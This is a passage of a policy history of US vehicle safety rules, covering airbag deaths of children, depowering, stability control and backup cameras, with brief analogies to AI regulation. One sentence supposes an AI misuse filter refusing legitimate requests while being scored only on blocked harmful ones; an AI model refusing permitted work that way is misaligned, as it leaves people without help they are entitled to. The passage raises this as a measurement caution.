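An airbag fills within milliseconds and pushes hardest at the start. NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Occupant Crash Protection* (2000) describes two ways this can kill. The plastic cover can strike a person as the bag breaks through it, or the bag can mold itself around the head or chest and then spring out to its full shape. The victims differed in height, weight, sex and age, but all were very close to the airbag when it fired.

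Some were close from the start. A rear-facing infant seat on the front passenger side puts the baby's head next to the dashboard, and some drivers, many of them short women, sat with their chests near the wheel. Most of the older children moved there during the accident. They wore no belt, the driver braked hard, and they slid or fell forward before the impact. NHTSA's *Counts of Frontal Air Bag Related Fatalities and Seriously Injured Persons* (2009) lists 29 infants in rear-facing seats and 138 front passengers who were children with no restraint or the wrong one. The adult dead were 92 drivers, at least 58 of them unbelted, and 13 passengers. (Exploding Takata inflators, which led to a later recall, are a separate problem.)

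The crashes were often minor. In September 1995, a five-month-old girl in California died in a Toyota Camry crash that changed the car's speed by less than 10 miles an hour. Her infant seat was belted in correctly.

The federal test contributed to these deaths. A car had to protect a dummy of an average-sized man in a 30-mile-an-hour crash into a rigid wall, once with a seat belt and once without. The unbelted test was harder to pass, so engineers designed the airbag around the unbelted man and used the belted test as a check. Most airbags then had a single level of power, so they hit a toddler in a 10-mile-an-hour crash with the force meant to stop a 172-pound man at 30 miles an hour. No federal test placed a dummy of a child or a small woman near the airbag. An AI regulator would make a similar mistake if it scored a misuse filter on the dangerous requests it blocked without counting the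 legitimate ones it refused.

The test's share of the blame is less clear. Carmakers and IIHS thought that it forced companies to make airbags too powerful, and European experience partly supports them. In northern Europe, where nearly everyone wore belts, many driver airbags were 30 to 50 percent smaller than American ones, and reviews of small samples of crashes found none of the serious injuries seen in the United States. But when American companies cut the power of their airbags for the 1998 model year, NHTSA found that most of the new ones still passed the old 30-mile-an-hour test with a dummy the size of an average man, by about the same margin as before. So the test did not require all of that force. It probably did harm by giving companies no reason to look for a gentler design, since a powerful airbag was a reliable way to pass and nobody measured the injuries it could cause.

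### Predicted and measured benefits

When the Department of Transportation issued the 1984 rule, NHTSA had estimates of how many deaths airbags would prevent in crashes from all directions. By 2001 it had enough crash records to measure their effect on drivers. Albaum gives both sets of figures.

| Protection | Predicted in 1984, front-seat deaths | Measured by 2001, driver deaths |
|---|---|---|
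| Airbag alone | 20 to 40 percent fewer | 14 percent fewer |
| Airbag with lap and shoulder belt | 45 to 55 percent fewer | 51 percent fewer |

The prediction for belts and airbags combined was good, mainly because belts provide most of the protection. Belts alone cut the risk of death in a car by about 45 percent. Out of 100 drivers who would have died with no protection, about 55 would still die with belts alone and 49 with belts and an airbag. The airbag therefore prevents 6 of the remaining 55 deaths among belted drivers, or about 11 percent. Even the low end of the prediction for airbags alone was too high, and the original case for protecting people who did not buckle up depended most on that prediction.

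NHTSA's earlier estimate of 12,000 lives saved a year, made in 1977, was further off, although it also covered automatic belts. In 2000 the agency expected airbags to save about 3,200 people a year once every car and light truck had them. Part of the gap exists because belt use rose from 14 percent in 1983 to about two thirds in 1997, which left fewer people for airbags to save.

Early results were worse on the passenger side. In September 1996 IIHS reported that passenger airbags cut passenger deaths in frontal crashes by 18 percent overall, but that deaths of children under 10 were 33 percent higher than expected. A NHTSA study released the following month found a 13.5 percent higher risk of death for children under 13, a figure that Albaum notes was missing from the press release. John Graham, a risk analyst at Harvard, told a public hearing in 1997 that passenger airbags were killing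 more children than they saved and were unacceptable in their existing form. He added that the cost of the health benefit would fall by about three quarters if all children rode restrained in the back.

In November 1996 NHTSA estimated that airbags had saved 1,500 drivers and 164 passengers, while its investigators knew of 31 crashes in which a passenger airbag had killed a child. That is about one child killed for every five passengers saved. The ratio later improved a great deal, and by January 2009 NHTSA estimated that airbags had saved 28,244 people, including 5,117 passengers. About 60 percent of those saved were not wearing belts, so the unbelted adults for whom the test was written did benefit.

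Albaum reports that 41 children had been killed by January 2004, which must be a misprint. NHTSA lists 166 children who died in crashes before that date, and the agency had already confirmed 92 by April 2000.

### The warnings that came first

Carmakers raised the danger to children near the dashboard at NHTSA's first public meeting on airbags in 1969. The 2000 rule includes a chronology of what the government knew about the risk. The Department of Transportation discussed the risk to people sitting too close when it issued its 1977 mandate. In 1981 Minicars, a research contractor, reported to NHTSA that it had built and tested devices to protect children near the dashboard, including an inflator with two levels of power.

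Carmakers repeated the warning before the 1984 rule. The department answered that technical solutions existed, but said it could not "state for certain" that airbags would never injure or kill a child. It decided against requiring airbags in every car partly because nobody had much experience with those solutions. The rule left companies free to use gentler airbags but gave them no incentive to do so.

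Ford raised the problem again in 1987, mentioning standing children and hard braking when it asked to delay protection on the passenger side. In 1991 Chrysler, with support from Ford and General Motors, persuaded NHTSA to change another standard to let passenger airbags open upwards from the top of the dashboard, which the companies thought less dangerous to children. In December 1991 NHTSA warned parents not to put rear-facing seats in front of an airbag. It based the warning on preliminary tests, before any infant had been hurt. That month, President George H. W. Bush signed the law requiring passenger airbags in every car, after very little debate in Congress.

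These warnings were weaker than they look in hindsight, because the companies giving them were also fighting the mandate. Carmakers withdrew the objection more than once, saying they could solve the problem. The solutions were not ready when passenger airbags went on sale, and no company held its airbags back for that reason. Airbag supporters also missed chances. In 1992 the carmakers' association asked NHTSA to require a label saying that an airbag could seriously injure or kill someone very close to the steering wheel. IIHS opposed the label, partly arguing that sitting close to the wheel was dangerous in any crash.

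A regulator could have learned most of what mattered about airbag injuries in a laboratory, without crashes or years of accident records. In one test in the 2000 rule, technicians place a child dummy against the dashboard of a stationary car and fire the airbag. The Minicars work suggests that a rough version of this test was possible by 1981, though NHTSA did not finish the specifications for its child dummies until shortly before the 2000 rule.

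The field trial that Secretary Coleman proposed in 1976 would have helped less with this danger. In 1996 and 1997, passenger airbags killed about 0.8 children a year for every million vehicles that had them. At that rate, 500,000 cars would have produced two deaths in five years, perhaps more in the 1970s, when fewer people wore belts. That is too few for any statistical comparison to detect. Investigators might still have noticed, because a child's death in a crash at 10 miles an hour is unusual enough to raise questions, and NHTSA did identify the actual cases one by one.

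### Labels and the back seat

NHTSA began with warnings, which were the quickest thing to change. It required a notice about airbags on the sun visor from 1993 and on rear-facing infant seats in 1994. In October 1995, after several deaths of older children, it told parents to put everyone under 12 in the back whenever possible. Carmakers, insurers, airbag suppliers and safety groups joined a national campaign in May 1996 and pledged nearly $10 million to it. More conspicuous labels followed in November.

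Parents listened to the warnings. In surveys for the campaign, the share who thought it safe for a child of 8 or under to ride in front of an airbag fell from 78 percent in 1996 to 18 percent in 2002. To see whether behavior had changed too, NHTSA looked at where 363,579 children had been sitting in crashes in Florida, Maryland and Utah. Between 1995 and 2001, the proportion riding in front fell from 26 to 8 percent for children up to age 3 and from 33 to 19 percent for those aged 4 to 7, but only from 39 to 35 percent for those aged 8 to 12. The campaign worked best where parents decided where the child sat, and warnings could do little to protect children who still rode in front.

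### Weaker airbags from the 1998 model year

In March 1997 NHTSA made it easier for carmakers to reduce the power of their airbags, a change known as depowering. Instead of crashing a car with an unbelted dummy into a wall, a company could now put the car on a sled that shot backwards, so that the dummy moved forward inside. The car's speed changed more gradually than it would in a wall crash. NHTSA later judged the sled test to be about as severe as hitting a wall at 22 miles an hour.

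NHTSA expected this change to cause some deaths, since weaker airbags might fail to stop large unbelted adults in severe crashes. Ricardo Martinez, an emergency physician who ran the agency, later said, "We placed the priority on children." NHTSA also argued that airbags could lose public support altogether if they became known for killing children, which would lead to more deaths in the long run than depowering them.

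Carmakers cut airbag power by less than NHTSA had predicted. The agency had expected cuts of 20 to 35 percent, but peak pressure in the airbags fell by 13 to 16 percent, and the rate of pressure increase fell by 24 to 30 percent. Carmakers also folded the bags differently and set some of them deeper into the steering wheel. The next table gives NHTSA's counts, up to the start of 2009, of children killed by passenger airbags, by vehicle model year.

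| Model year | Vehicles with passenger airbags (millions) | Children killed | Deaths per million vehicles per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1994 | 5.9 | 25 | 0.355 |
| 1995 | 10.0 | 62 | 0.539 |
| 1996 | 10.2 | 37 | 0.330 |
| 1997 | 13.7 | 33 | 0.234 |
| 1998 | 14.5 | 9 | 0.065 |
| 1999 | 16.1 | 5 | 0.035 |
| 2000 | 17.1 | 3 | 0.022 |
| 2001 | 16.4 | 3 | 0.025 |
| 2002 | 16.9 | 1 | 0.009 |
| 2003 | 15.6 | 1 | 0.012 |

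The rate fell by 72 percent between the 1997 and 1998 models. Similar parents drove cars from both years on the same roads, so the back-seat campaign can't explain much of that drop, although the 1997 models had an extra year on the road when the danger was at its worst. The steady decline before and after 1998 is probably due more to parents' behavior and other design changes.

The loss of protection for adults that NHTSA had feared did not appear. In April 2003 a panel of carmakers, officials and safety groups, which relied partly on industry-funded data, heard several statistical studies. Most found that the newer airbags protected people slightly better than the old ones.

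### On-off switches

Weaker airbags in new cars did not help people in the tens of millions of vehicles that already had powerful ones. In January 1997 NHTSA proposed letting dealers disconnect an airbag for any owner who asked. Letters from the public mostly favored the idea. Carmakers and insurers lobbied hard against it because they expected people to disconnect airbags that would have saved them. Brian O'Neill, the president of IIHS, supported the proposal even though insurers funded the institute. He thought few people would benefit, but feared Congress might repeal the airbag requirement if owners could not disconnect their airbags.

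The final rule, in November 1997, was narrower. It let owners install an on-off switch if NHTSA approved their request, and it limited approval to four groups:

- people who had to carry an infant in a rear-facing seat in the front
- people who had to carry a child aged 1 to 12 in the front
- drivers who could not sit at least 10 inches from the wheel
- people with certain medical conditions

Few vehicle owners applied for an airbag switch, although 19 percent of drivers surveyed in three states in January 1997 had said they would have the passenger airbag disconnected. By the end of October 1999, NHTSA had approved 57,183 requests, fewer than one for every thousand vehicles with a driver airbag, and knew of only 11,195 switches that garages had installed. Some dealers refused to do the work because they feared lawsuits, and in July 1998 NHTSA listed only 19 willing businesses in California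 and one in Alabama. That helps explain why so few approved owners got a switch, but not why so few people applied. By the time the rule came out, most parents could avoid the danger for free by putting the child in the back.

### The 2000 rule and the dispute over test speed

In June 1998 Congress ordered NHTSA to require advanced airbags, which adapt to the crash or the occupant. The agency issued its rule in May 2000. The rule specified dummies of a one-year-old, a three-year-old, a six-year-old, a small woman and an average man, instead of the average man alone. A carmaker could protect children either by turning off the passenger airbag when a seat sensor detected a child, or by making the airbag inflate gently enough that a child dummy against the dashboard would pass the injury limits. The driver's-side test placed the small-woman dummy against the steering wheel.

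The phase-in began in September 2003, and every new car and light truck had to comply from the 2007 model year. NHTSA had planned to require 35 percent of each company's vehicles to comply in the first year, but it cut this to 20 percent in January 2003 because suppliers could not make enough parts. The 2007 model year, the first in which all new vehicles had to meet a test designed to prevent airbags from killing children, came fourteen years after the first confirmed death of a child.

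Almost everyone agreed on the tests for children, but they disagreed about how fast the crash test for unbelted adults should be once the sled test ended. Carmakers, airbag suppliers, IIHS, the National Safety Council and eventually the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents, wanted 25 miles an hour. The consumer groups Public Citizen and the Center for Auto Safety wanted to go back to 30, as did Parents for Safer Air Bags, founded by parents whose children had been killed by airbags.

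These parents asked for the harsher test because they believed that crude airbags that fired in minor crashes were at fault, and that companies could build airbags with two levels of power that protected everybody. The energy of a crash rises with the square of the speed, so a crash at 30 miles an hour has 44 percent more energy than one at 25. NHTSA estimated that 248 to 413 more people would die each year if companies built airbags that only just passed at 25.

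The other side feared that a 30-mile-an-hour test would force companies to put the power back. IIHS also argued that people who died in severe crashes had mostly been thrown out of the car or crushed by it, so stronger airbags would not have saved them. (Albaum's account of the dispute relies a good deal on IIHS, which published the book.)

NHTSA at first leaned towards a test speed of 25 miles an hour for a few years, followed by 30. In its own tests, the vast majority of current vehicles already passed at 30 with the dummy representing an average man, which undercut the carmakers' claim that this speed would require more powerful airbags in general. Passing with the small-woman dummy was harder. With her seat all the way forward, the airbag has very little time to reach her in a 30-mile-an-hour crash, so even its low-power stage would have to inflate quickly. But that stage also fires in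 minor crashes, when a child may be leaning on the dashboard. NHTSA had also run only three unbelted tests at 30 miles an hour with the small-woman dummy in light trucks.

NHTSA set 25 mph as an "interim" speed for the unbelted test and promised to collect more data. It also raised the speed of the belted test with the average-sized male dummy from 30 to 35 mph, starting in September 2007. O'Neill, who was on one side of the dispute, believed that NHTSA's staff were divided and that Mortimer Downey, the deputy secretary of transportation, had made the choice.

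Later evidence favors the lower test speed but does not settle the matter. The 2003 panel found no loss of protection, but most of the airbags it studied could have passed the average-man test at 30 mph anyway. By the end of 2008, NHTSA had not confirmed any child deaths from airbags in vehicles of model year 2004 or later. That is weak evidence about the rule's effect, because the death rate for 2002 and 2003 models had already fallen to about 0.01 per million vehicles a year before any company had to comply. At that rate, airbags in the 2004 to 2008 models would have killed only about two children. However, some companies had been adding the new sensors and inflators early, so the rule may have had an effect before its deadline.

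### Side airbags

Volvo introduced side airbags in its 1995 luxury model, and other companies copied it without any federal requirement. For the 1999 model year, Albaum counts 45 models that had them as standard equipment and 11 others that offered them as an option. NHTSA, Canada's transport department and General Motors all said that crash tests showed a possible danger to children, though nobody had yet reported a serious injury.

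NHTSA held a public meeting in April 1999. The Center for Auto Safety asked for a federal standard, but in May Martinez instead asked the carmakers' two main trade associations to develop a plan. They formed a working group with IIHS and the restraint suppliers, chaired by Adrian Lund, an IIHS researcher. In August 2000 the group published test procedures that used dummies of children, adolescents and small adults leaning against or lying near the airbag, and carmakers agreed to follow them when designing new systems. The work took about fifteen months, whereas federal tests for the same danger from frontal airbags came more than thirty years after the first warning.

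Consumer groups correctly objected that the government could not enforce a voluntary procedure, but the companies had unusually strong reasons to cooperate. Frontal airbags had killed about 100 children by the time Martinez asked, and NHTSA could have written a rule if the industry had refused. No law set a date by which every car had to have side airbags, so a company whose design failed the tests could wait. By 2003 IIHS had enough crash data to estimate the benefit. In collisions on the driver's side, side airbags that protected the head as well as the chest cut the driver's risk of death by 45 percent, and those that protected only the chest cut it by 11 percent.

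## Electronic stability control

Like the side airbag, electronic stability control first reached American buyers in expensive cars, without a federal requirement. Mercedes-Benz and BMW began installing it in some luxury models in 1997, and by 2001 it was standard on nearly all of their cars. By the 2006 model year, about 29 percent of new cars, vans, pickups and sport utility vehicles (SUVs) of up to 10,000 pounds had it. These figures come from NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Electronic Stability Control Systems; Controls and Displays* (2007), the final rule that made the system compulsory. The agency had records of thousands of crashes to learn from when deciding on this rule, compared with 89 deployments when it was deciding on airbags in 1976.

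### How the system prevents a spin

Drivers usually lose control when either the rear tires slide and the car spins, or the front tires slide and the car plows toward the outside of the curve. In everyday driving, a car turns in proportion to how far the driver turns the wheel, and people learn to count on that. On dry pavement, this stops being true once the sideways acceleration passes about half the acceleration of gravity, as it can in a hard swerve. A very skilled driver can still recover from a spin by briefly steering the other way, but most people in a panic don't.

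The system's computer works out how fast the car should be turning and compares that with how fast it is turning. For a car following a circle of radius r at speed v, the sideways acceleration a equals v²/r. The car's heading changes at the rate v/r, or a/v, which engineers call the yaw rate. A car moving at 20 meters a second (about 45 miles an hour) with a sideways acceleration of 5 meters per second squared should therefore turn by 0.25 radians, or about 14 degrees, every second. If the yaw sensor reads 20 degrees a second, the rear is sliding out. The computer also reads the steering wheel angle, which shows where the driver wants to go. If the car is turning more slowly than it should for that angle, the front is sliding wide.

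The system corrects the slide by braking a single wheel, which rotates the car. In a left-hand curve it brakes the right front wheel to stop a spin and the left rear wheel to stop plowing, and it can also cut engine power. Steering loses much of its effect as the tires approach their limit, but braking one wheel still works, so the system can do things that an expert driver can't. It cannot create grip, though, so a car going far too fast will still drift off the road. It also does nothing for a driver who has fallen asleep.

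### Evidence from a simulator and from crash records

Researchers at the University of Iowa tested 120 drivers in a simulator, half of them with stability control switched on. The drivers faced a car backing into their lane, a curve that tightened without warning and a sudden gust of wind. They lost control in 50 of 179 runs without the system and in 6 of 179 runs with it, a drop of 88 percent.

A simulator can't show how often real drivers get into such trouble, so NHTSA also compared crashes of the same models before and after the system became standard. Comparing raw counts would be misleading, because the newer cars had fewer crashes of every kind simply from spending less time on the road. The analysts needed a control group, a type of crash that the system could not affect, to measure how much each set of cars had been driven.

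A preliminary study in 2004 used multi-vehicle crashes as a baseline for estimating the effect of electronic stability control on single-vehicle crashes. In five states, cars without the system had 1,483 single-vehicle crashes and 19,444 multi-vehicle crashes, while cars with it had 699 and 14,090. If the system had made no difference, the cars with it would have had about 1,075 single-vehicle crashes. The actual number was 35 percent lower.

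This control group was not ideal, since a car that doesn't skid may also avoid hitting another car. The next study used a narrower group, limited to vehicles that were parked, backing up or barely moving, that were hit from behind, or whose drivers were not at fault in a collision on a dry road. With data from seven states, NHTSA found that stability control cut single-vehicle crashes by 34 percent for cars and 59 percent for SUVs. It cut single-vehicle rollovers by 71 percent for cars and 84 percent for SUVs.

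The rollover figures mattered most for policy. Rollovers killed 10,836 people in light vehicles in 2005, about a third of all occupant deaths. Most single-vehicle rollovers happen after the vehicle has left the road and hit a curb, a ditch or soft ground, so a system that keeps it on the road also prevents rollovers. SUVs benefit most because they sit high and tip more easily.

The evidence had some weaknesses. The vehicles were mostly luxury models, and no pickups or minivans had the system yet. The estimates for fatal rollovers relied on only 12 such crashes of cars with the system and 9 of SUVs with it. Cars with stability control also had 34 percent fewer collisions with pedestrians, cyclists and animals, which looks wrong because drivers rarely skid before such collisions. Chance or some other difference between the cars probably explains it. Carmakers' associations warned that the estimates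 might be "overly optimistic". NHTSA answered that studies from Europe, Japan and IIHS had found similar effects. This was a fair reply because those studies used different cars and records.

### What the 2007 rule required and cost

Most cars without stability control spin out in the test NHTSA chose. The car coasts at 50 miles an hour while a machine swings the steering wheel one way and then the other, through larger and larger angles. One second after the wheel is straight, the car must be rotating at no more than 35 percent of its peak rate, and after 1.75 seconds at no more than 20 percent. A car that hardly responded to its steering would easily meet these limits, so most vehicles must also move at least 6 feet sideways within 1.07 seconds of a set point early in the maneuver.

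The test covers spinning but not plowing. NHTSA had no repeatable test for plowing and expected that developing one would take several more years. Rather than wait, it wrote a list of required components into the standard, which departs from the usual performance standard. It also required makers to explain, if asked, how their systems deal with plowing. An AI regulator with only a partial test could similarly require a particular safeguard and documents explaining it while researchers work on the rest of the test.

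NHTSA's *Final Regulatory Impact Analysis FMVSS No. 126 Electronic Stability Control Systems* (2007) estimated that electronic stability control cost $111 per vehicle, or $479 if the vehicle also needed antilock brakes, which stability control requires. Most vehicles would have had one or both systems without the rule, so its average cost was about $58 per new vehicle. The average was $90 for cars and $29 for light trucks, because 99 percent of light trucks would already have had antilock brakes. The total cost was $985 million a year, based on annual sales of 17 million vehicles.

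NHTSA estimated that stability control would save 5,300 to 9,600 lives a year once every light vehicle on the road had it. Only part of that benefit would be due to the rule. Even so, the rule cost less than $450,000 for each life saved, with injuries counted as fractions of a life, when the agency valued preventing a death at $3.75 million. The agency called it the most cost-effective rule it was then working on.

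### A quick rule and a faster phase-in

The rule had little of the political trouble that the airbag mandate had. NHTSA had been working on rollovers since the early 1990s, and in 2001 it began publishing rollover ratings for new models. Automakers responded by building wider SUVs, but many buyers still wanted tall ones. In 2005 Congress ordered the agency to set "performance criteria" that would reduce rollovers, "consistent with stability enhancing technologies". The law did not name stability control. Congress set deadlines of October 2006 for a proposal and April 2009 for a final rule. NHTSA published the proposal in September 2006 and the final rule in April 2007, two years ahead of the deadline.

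Nearly all carmakers, suppliers and safety groups supported a mandate. A few private citizens objected, some because the system might take control away from the driver. One suggested standardizing the systems carmakers installed voluntarily and monitoring their performance before requiring them. The trade association for specialty car parts asked for a delay because nobody knew how the system would react to different wheels, tires or suspensions. NHTSA replied that each year of delay would lead to 1,547 to 2,534 more deaths over the lifetimes of that year's vehicles, and that the association had not shown that any product caused a problem.

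The main dispute was over how quickly manufacturers should have to install electronic stability control. In April 2006 NHTSA asked seven manufacturers for their production plans, and six of them, which built about 87 percent of new light vehicles, supplied them in confidence. The agency nevertheless proposed a fairly lenient phase-in. Safety groups objected that the companies were already moving about as fast as the proposal required. After reviewing the plans again, NHTSA raised the percentages of vehicles that had to comply during the phase-in.

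| Vehicles built from | Proposed share | Final share |
|---|---|---|
| September 2008 | 30 percent | 55 percent |
| September 2009 | 60 percent | 75 percent |
| September 2010 | 90 percent | 95 percent |
| September 2011 | All | All |

NHTSA described this as the most aggressive schedule it thought reasonable, but it tried not to require the system in any model for which the manufacturer had not planned to offer it at least as an option. Companies that got ahead of the schedule earned credits to use later in the phase-in. Most companies could meet the requirements for the first two years without changing their plans.

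Carmakers objected to the proposed rules for warning lights and switches. No member of the two main trade associations had a system that fully met them, and Honda said every one of its models would need a new instrument panel. NHTSA put off those requirements until September 2011, reasoning that preventing skids mattered far more than uniform symbols. This was sensible, because insisting on the symbols from the start would have kept cars with working stability control from counting toward the phase-in.

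### Re-estimates after 2007

NHTSA has reexamined the question three times since the rule. The next table compares estimates of how much the system reduces rollovers in single-vehicle crashes. The estimates use slightly different definitions of a rollover.

| Year of estimate | Crashes studied | Cars | SUVs or light trucks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2007 | Fatal, 1997 to 2004 | 69 percent | 88 percent (SUVs) |
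| 2011 | Fatal, 1997 to 2009 | 56 percent | 74 percent |
| 2014 | Fatal, 1994 to 2011 | 60 percent | 74 percent |
| 2025 | All police-reported, 2013 to 2015 | 48 percent, all types together | |

The 2011 study also estimated that the system prevented 47 percent of fatal crashes in which a car hit a fixed object, slightly more than for light trucks. The NHTSA analyst who had questioned the airbag estimates in 1976 considered this implausibly high and blamed a shortage of data. *Updated Estimates of Fatality Reduction by Electronic Stability Control* (Kahane, 2014) repeated the comparison with 59 car models and 54 light truck models. By then the system had spread to cheaper cars and pickups. Kahane left some models out of the rollover analysis because they had gained curtain airbags designed for rollovers at about the same time as stability control, and the curtains could have prevented some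 of the deaths.

For cars, fatal rollovers fell from 353 to 98, while crashes in the control group fell from 1,437 to 986. If rollovers had fallen only in proportion to the control group, there would have been about 242, so 98 represents a 60 percent reduction. For all fatal single-vehicle crashes, excluding those that killed pedestrians or cyclists, the reductions were 38 percent for cars and 56 percent for light trucks, compared with 35 percent for cars and 67 percent for SUVs in 2007. The estimate for cars changed little, and the lower one for light trucks may partly reflect the addition of pickups and vans to the sample. Kahane also found no significant effect on fatal collisions with pedestrians, which supports the suspicion that the earlier result was spurious.

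The most recent estimate uses crashes of every severity. *Evaluation of Electronic Stability Control* (Webb, 2025) compared 122 models before and after the change, adjusting for travel speed and vehicle type, and found a 47.7 percent lower risk of a rollover, with a wide uncertainty range of 16 to 67 percent. The analysis left out about half of the vehicles because the police reports gave no travel speed for them. It also compared rollovers with all other crashes, including other single-vehicle crashes that stability control helps to prevent, which probably makes the estimate a little too low.

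Even the lowest of these estimates would have justified the rule, since a benefit half as large as NHTSA predicted would still have far exceeded the cost. But the studies measure the effect of the system, so they don't show how many of the lives it saved were due to the rule.

### How many lives the rule itself saved

NHTSA credited the rule with 1,547 to 2,534 of the 5,300 to 9,600 lives saved each year. The six companies' plans showed that 71 percent of 2011 models would have stability control without any rule, so the agency used that share as its baseline and counted only the benefit of equipping the remaining 29 percent. It attributed the rest to voluntary adoption.

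Mashaw and Harfst object that even this is too generous, because the figure can recur every year only if companies would never have gone past 71 percent. Ford had announced in September 2006 that all its light vehicles would have the system by the 2010 model year. A company that left out a cheap device that nearly all its rivals installed would also risk lawsuits. By extending the industry's trend, they estimate that every new vehicle would have had stability control sometime between 2012 and 2015 anyway. They admit they can't be certain, because NHTSA still treats the companies' plans as trade secrets and would not release them.

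Suppose that, without a rule, the share of new vehicles with electronic stability control had climbed steadily from 71 percent in 2011 to 100 percent in 2015. The shortfall would have been about 22 percentage points in 2012, 14 in 2013 and 7 in 2014, which adds up to one and a half times the 29-point gap that NHTSA assumed for every year. By NHTSA's figures, closing a 29-point gap in one year's vehicles saves 1,547 to 2,534 lives over the time those vehicles are on the road. The rule would therefore have saved 2,300 to 3,800 people in total through vehicles built after the phase-in, whereas NHTSA's method would credit it with that many for roughly every eighteen months of production. If full adoption had come in 2012 without the rule, the rule would have achieved nothing beyond its gains during the phase-in.

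The rule looks just as cost-effective with either baseline, since its costs and benefits shrink together. The choice of baseline matters more for judging how much NHTSA accomplishes overall.

### From forcing technology to codifying practice

Stability control is the leading example in Mashaw and Harfst's account of NHTSA's shift from forcing new technology to codifying industry practice. The rule took its definition of stability control from the industry's own engineering society, and 98 percent of existing systems already met its technical requirements. Congress had ordered the rule and its benefits far exceeded its costs, so neither Congress nor the White House had much reason to object, and no carmaker had a motive to sue. It accounted for more than half of the benefits that NHTSA claimed for its major rules from 2002 to 2013. Mashaw and Harfst argue that all eight of those rules largely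 required what companies were already doing or had promised to do.

The rule on side impacts followed a similar path. In December 2003 carmakers promised that by September 2009 all their vehicles would meet new criteria for protecting people in side and front crashes. NHTSA proposed its own standard within six months, Congress ordered one in 2005, and the final rule came in 2007. It went further than the promise by covering the front passenger as well as the driver, and the chest and abdomen as well as the head. Mashaw and Harfst doubt that companies would have protected only the driver for long. That is plausible, but it can't be tested because the rule required companies to protect the passenger too.

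A defender of the stability control rule can reply that a mandate mainly affects the last vehicles to adopt a feature, which are often the cheapest. Kahane notes that most early installations were in luxury cars and expensive SUVs, and that the system was not available in most new vehicles until the 2010 model year, when the phase-in was already under way. Mashaw and Harfst call the cost "extremely modest", which is true of the $58 average, but NHTSA's figures imply that about one new car in seven would still have lacked antilock brakes in 2011. The maker of such a car would have had to add $479 of equipment, which is a lot for a small car that competes on price. The buyer also doesn't get the whole benefit, since some of it goes to people in other vehicles.

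Some expensive cars also lacked stability control. When NHTSA checked, none of the four smallest American makers, which together sold about 1,700 vehicles a year, had it. The rule excused these makers from the phase-in but not from the final deadline. California's SB 53 does nearly the reverse by putting its heaviest duties on the largest AI developers, and the major developers had already published safety frameworks. That may be right if only the largest developers can build the most dangerous models, but it exempts from those duties the companies that a rule would be most likely to change.

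The baseline may also be wrong. NHTSA acknowledged that the companies' plans might already reflect the 2005 law, since any carmaker could see that a requirement was coming. If so, the mandate caused some of the rise to 71 percent, and NHTSA understated its effect. The share of new vehicles with the system rose from 10 percent in 2003 to 29 percent in 2006, mostly before the law could have affected production. At that pace, it would have reached only about 61 percent in 2011 and 100 percent in 2017. Adoption rarely follows a straight line, so this projection is weak evidence, but it puts universal adoption at least two years later than Mashaw and Harfst do. They are probably right that the system would have become nearly universal without a rule, though the cheapest cars could easily have lacked it until the late 2010s.

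## Backup cameras

A mandate was harder to justify for backup cameras than for stability control, which was cheap and prevented thousands of deaths. NHTSA estimated that the camera rule's costs would exceed the benefits the agency could express in dollars by at least $161 million a year, but it issued the rule anyway.

### The Gulbransen Act

In 2002 Greg Gulbransen, a doctor in New York State, ran over his two-year-old son Cameron while backing his SUV into the driveway. He had checked his mirrors and looked over his shoulder, but Cameron was too small to appear in the mirrors. The federal mirror standard required a view of the road from 61 meters behind the car to the horizon, but not of the ground just behind the bumper.

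Consumer groups and parents who had been through similar accidents campaigned for a law, and President George W. Bush signed the Cameron Gulbransen Kids Transportation Safety Act on February 28, 2008. Congress gave the Department of Transportation three years to finish a rule expanding what drivers can see behind them. The department could choose mirrors, sensors, cameras or something else, and could set different requirements for different types of vehicle. It could also extend the deadline if it explained why to two congressional committees.

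Congress did not say how to choose among the technologies. Cass Sunstein's *Rear Visibility and Some Problems for Economic Analysis* (2019) lists six tests the department might have used, from the safest technology at any price to the cheapest one available. Sunstein, a law professor, took part in much of what he describes, because from 2009 to 2012 he ran the White House office that reviews federal rules. Congress's budget office had estimated that cameras would cost about $350 a car, which turned out to be far too high.

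### Four postponements and a lawsuit

In 2009 NHTSA officials asked to meet with Sunstein and showed him early estimates. Extra mirrors would cost little and do almost nothing, sensors would do slightly more, and cameras would save a significant number of lives at roughly $15 million per life. By the usual measure, all three options would cost more than they were worth, and cameras had the largest net cost. White House guidance is based on the net total, so Sunstein's office would normally have pressed for mirrors. Over the objections of some of his staff, he signaled that the office would probably accept cameras. He reasoned that only cameras would reduce the deaths by much, that many victims were very young, and that benefits nobody had put in dollar terms would probably make up the difference.

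NHTSA proposed the rule in December 2010, leaving less than three months before the deadline. The department then postponed it four times.

| New deadline | Reason the department gave |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2011 | More time for comments, a hearing and a technical workshop |
| February 29, 2012 | Many comments on complex issues |
| December 31, 2012 | Research on more kinds of drivers and vehicles |
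| January 2, 2015 | Study of crashes involving cars that already had cameras |

For much of this time the rule was at the White House. According to the Center for Effective Government, an advocacy group, NHTSA sent a final version there on November 16, 2011. The department withdrew it 19 months later and announced the last postponement. Sunstein writes that officials worried about a billion-dollar burden on struggling carmakers, the small number of lives at stake, and the chance that cameras would distract drivers. His office also had about 45 people to handle 120 or more rules at a time. Of these concerns, only driver distraction called for more research, and the research done in 2012 changed none of NHTSA's decisions.

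In September 2013, Gulbransen sued along with three safety and consumer groups and Susan Auriemma, who had backed over and injured her three-year-old daughter. They asked a federal appeals court in New York to order the department to issue the rule. The department issued it on March 31, 2014, the day before the court was due to hear the case, according to *Eliminating cars’ blind spots to save lives* by Public Citizen, which represented the plaintiffs. NHTSA explained that its investigators had found only two crashes involving cars with cameras, so it would learn little by waiting longer. This was true, but the date suggests that the lawsuit mattered more.

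NHTSA regularly misses deadlines. Legis1's *NHTSA Facing Implementation Backlog On Mandated Safety Rules* (2026) reports that Congress ordered 22 rules from the agency between 2012 and 2015. By 2022 it had finished six, all late.

### Cameras, sensors and mirrors

NHTSA's final rule, *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Rear Visibility* (2014), reports that reversing vehicles killed 267 people outside the vehicle and injured 15,000 each year. Cars and light trucks, the vehicles covered by the Act, caused 210 of the deaths. Children under five made up 39 percent of those 210 victims, and more than half of these children were one year old. People aged 70 or older made up 29 percent. Congress had also mentioned disabled people, but in four years of records NHTSA identified only one death of a visually impaired pedestrian and two injuries to people in wheelchairs.

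To estimate how many of these crashes a device would prevent, NHTSA multiplied three percentages. The first is the share of crashes that a perfect driver could avoid with the device. The second is how often the device shows or detects the person, and the third is how often real drivers then stop in time.

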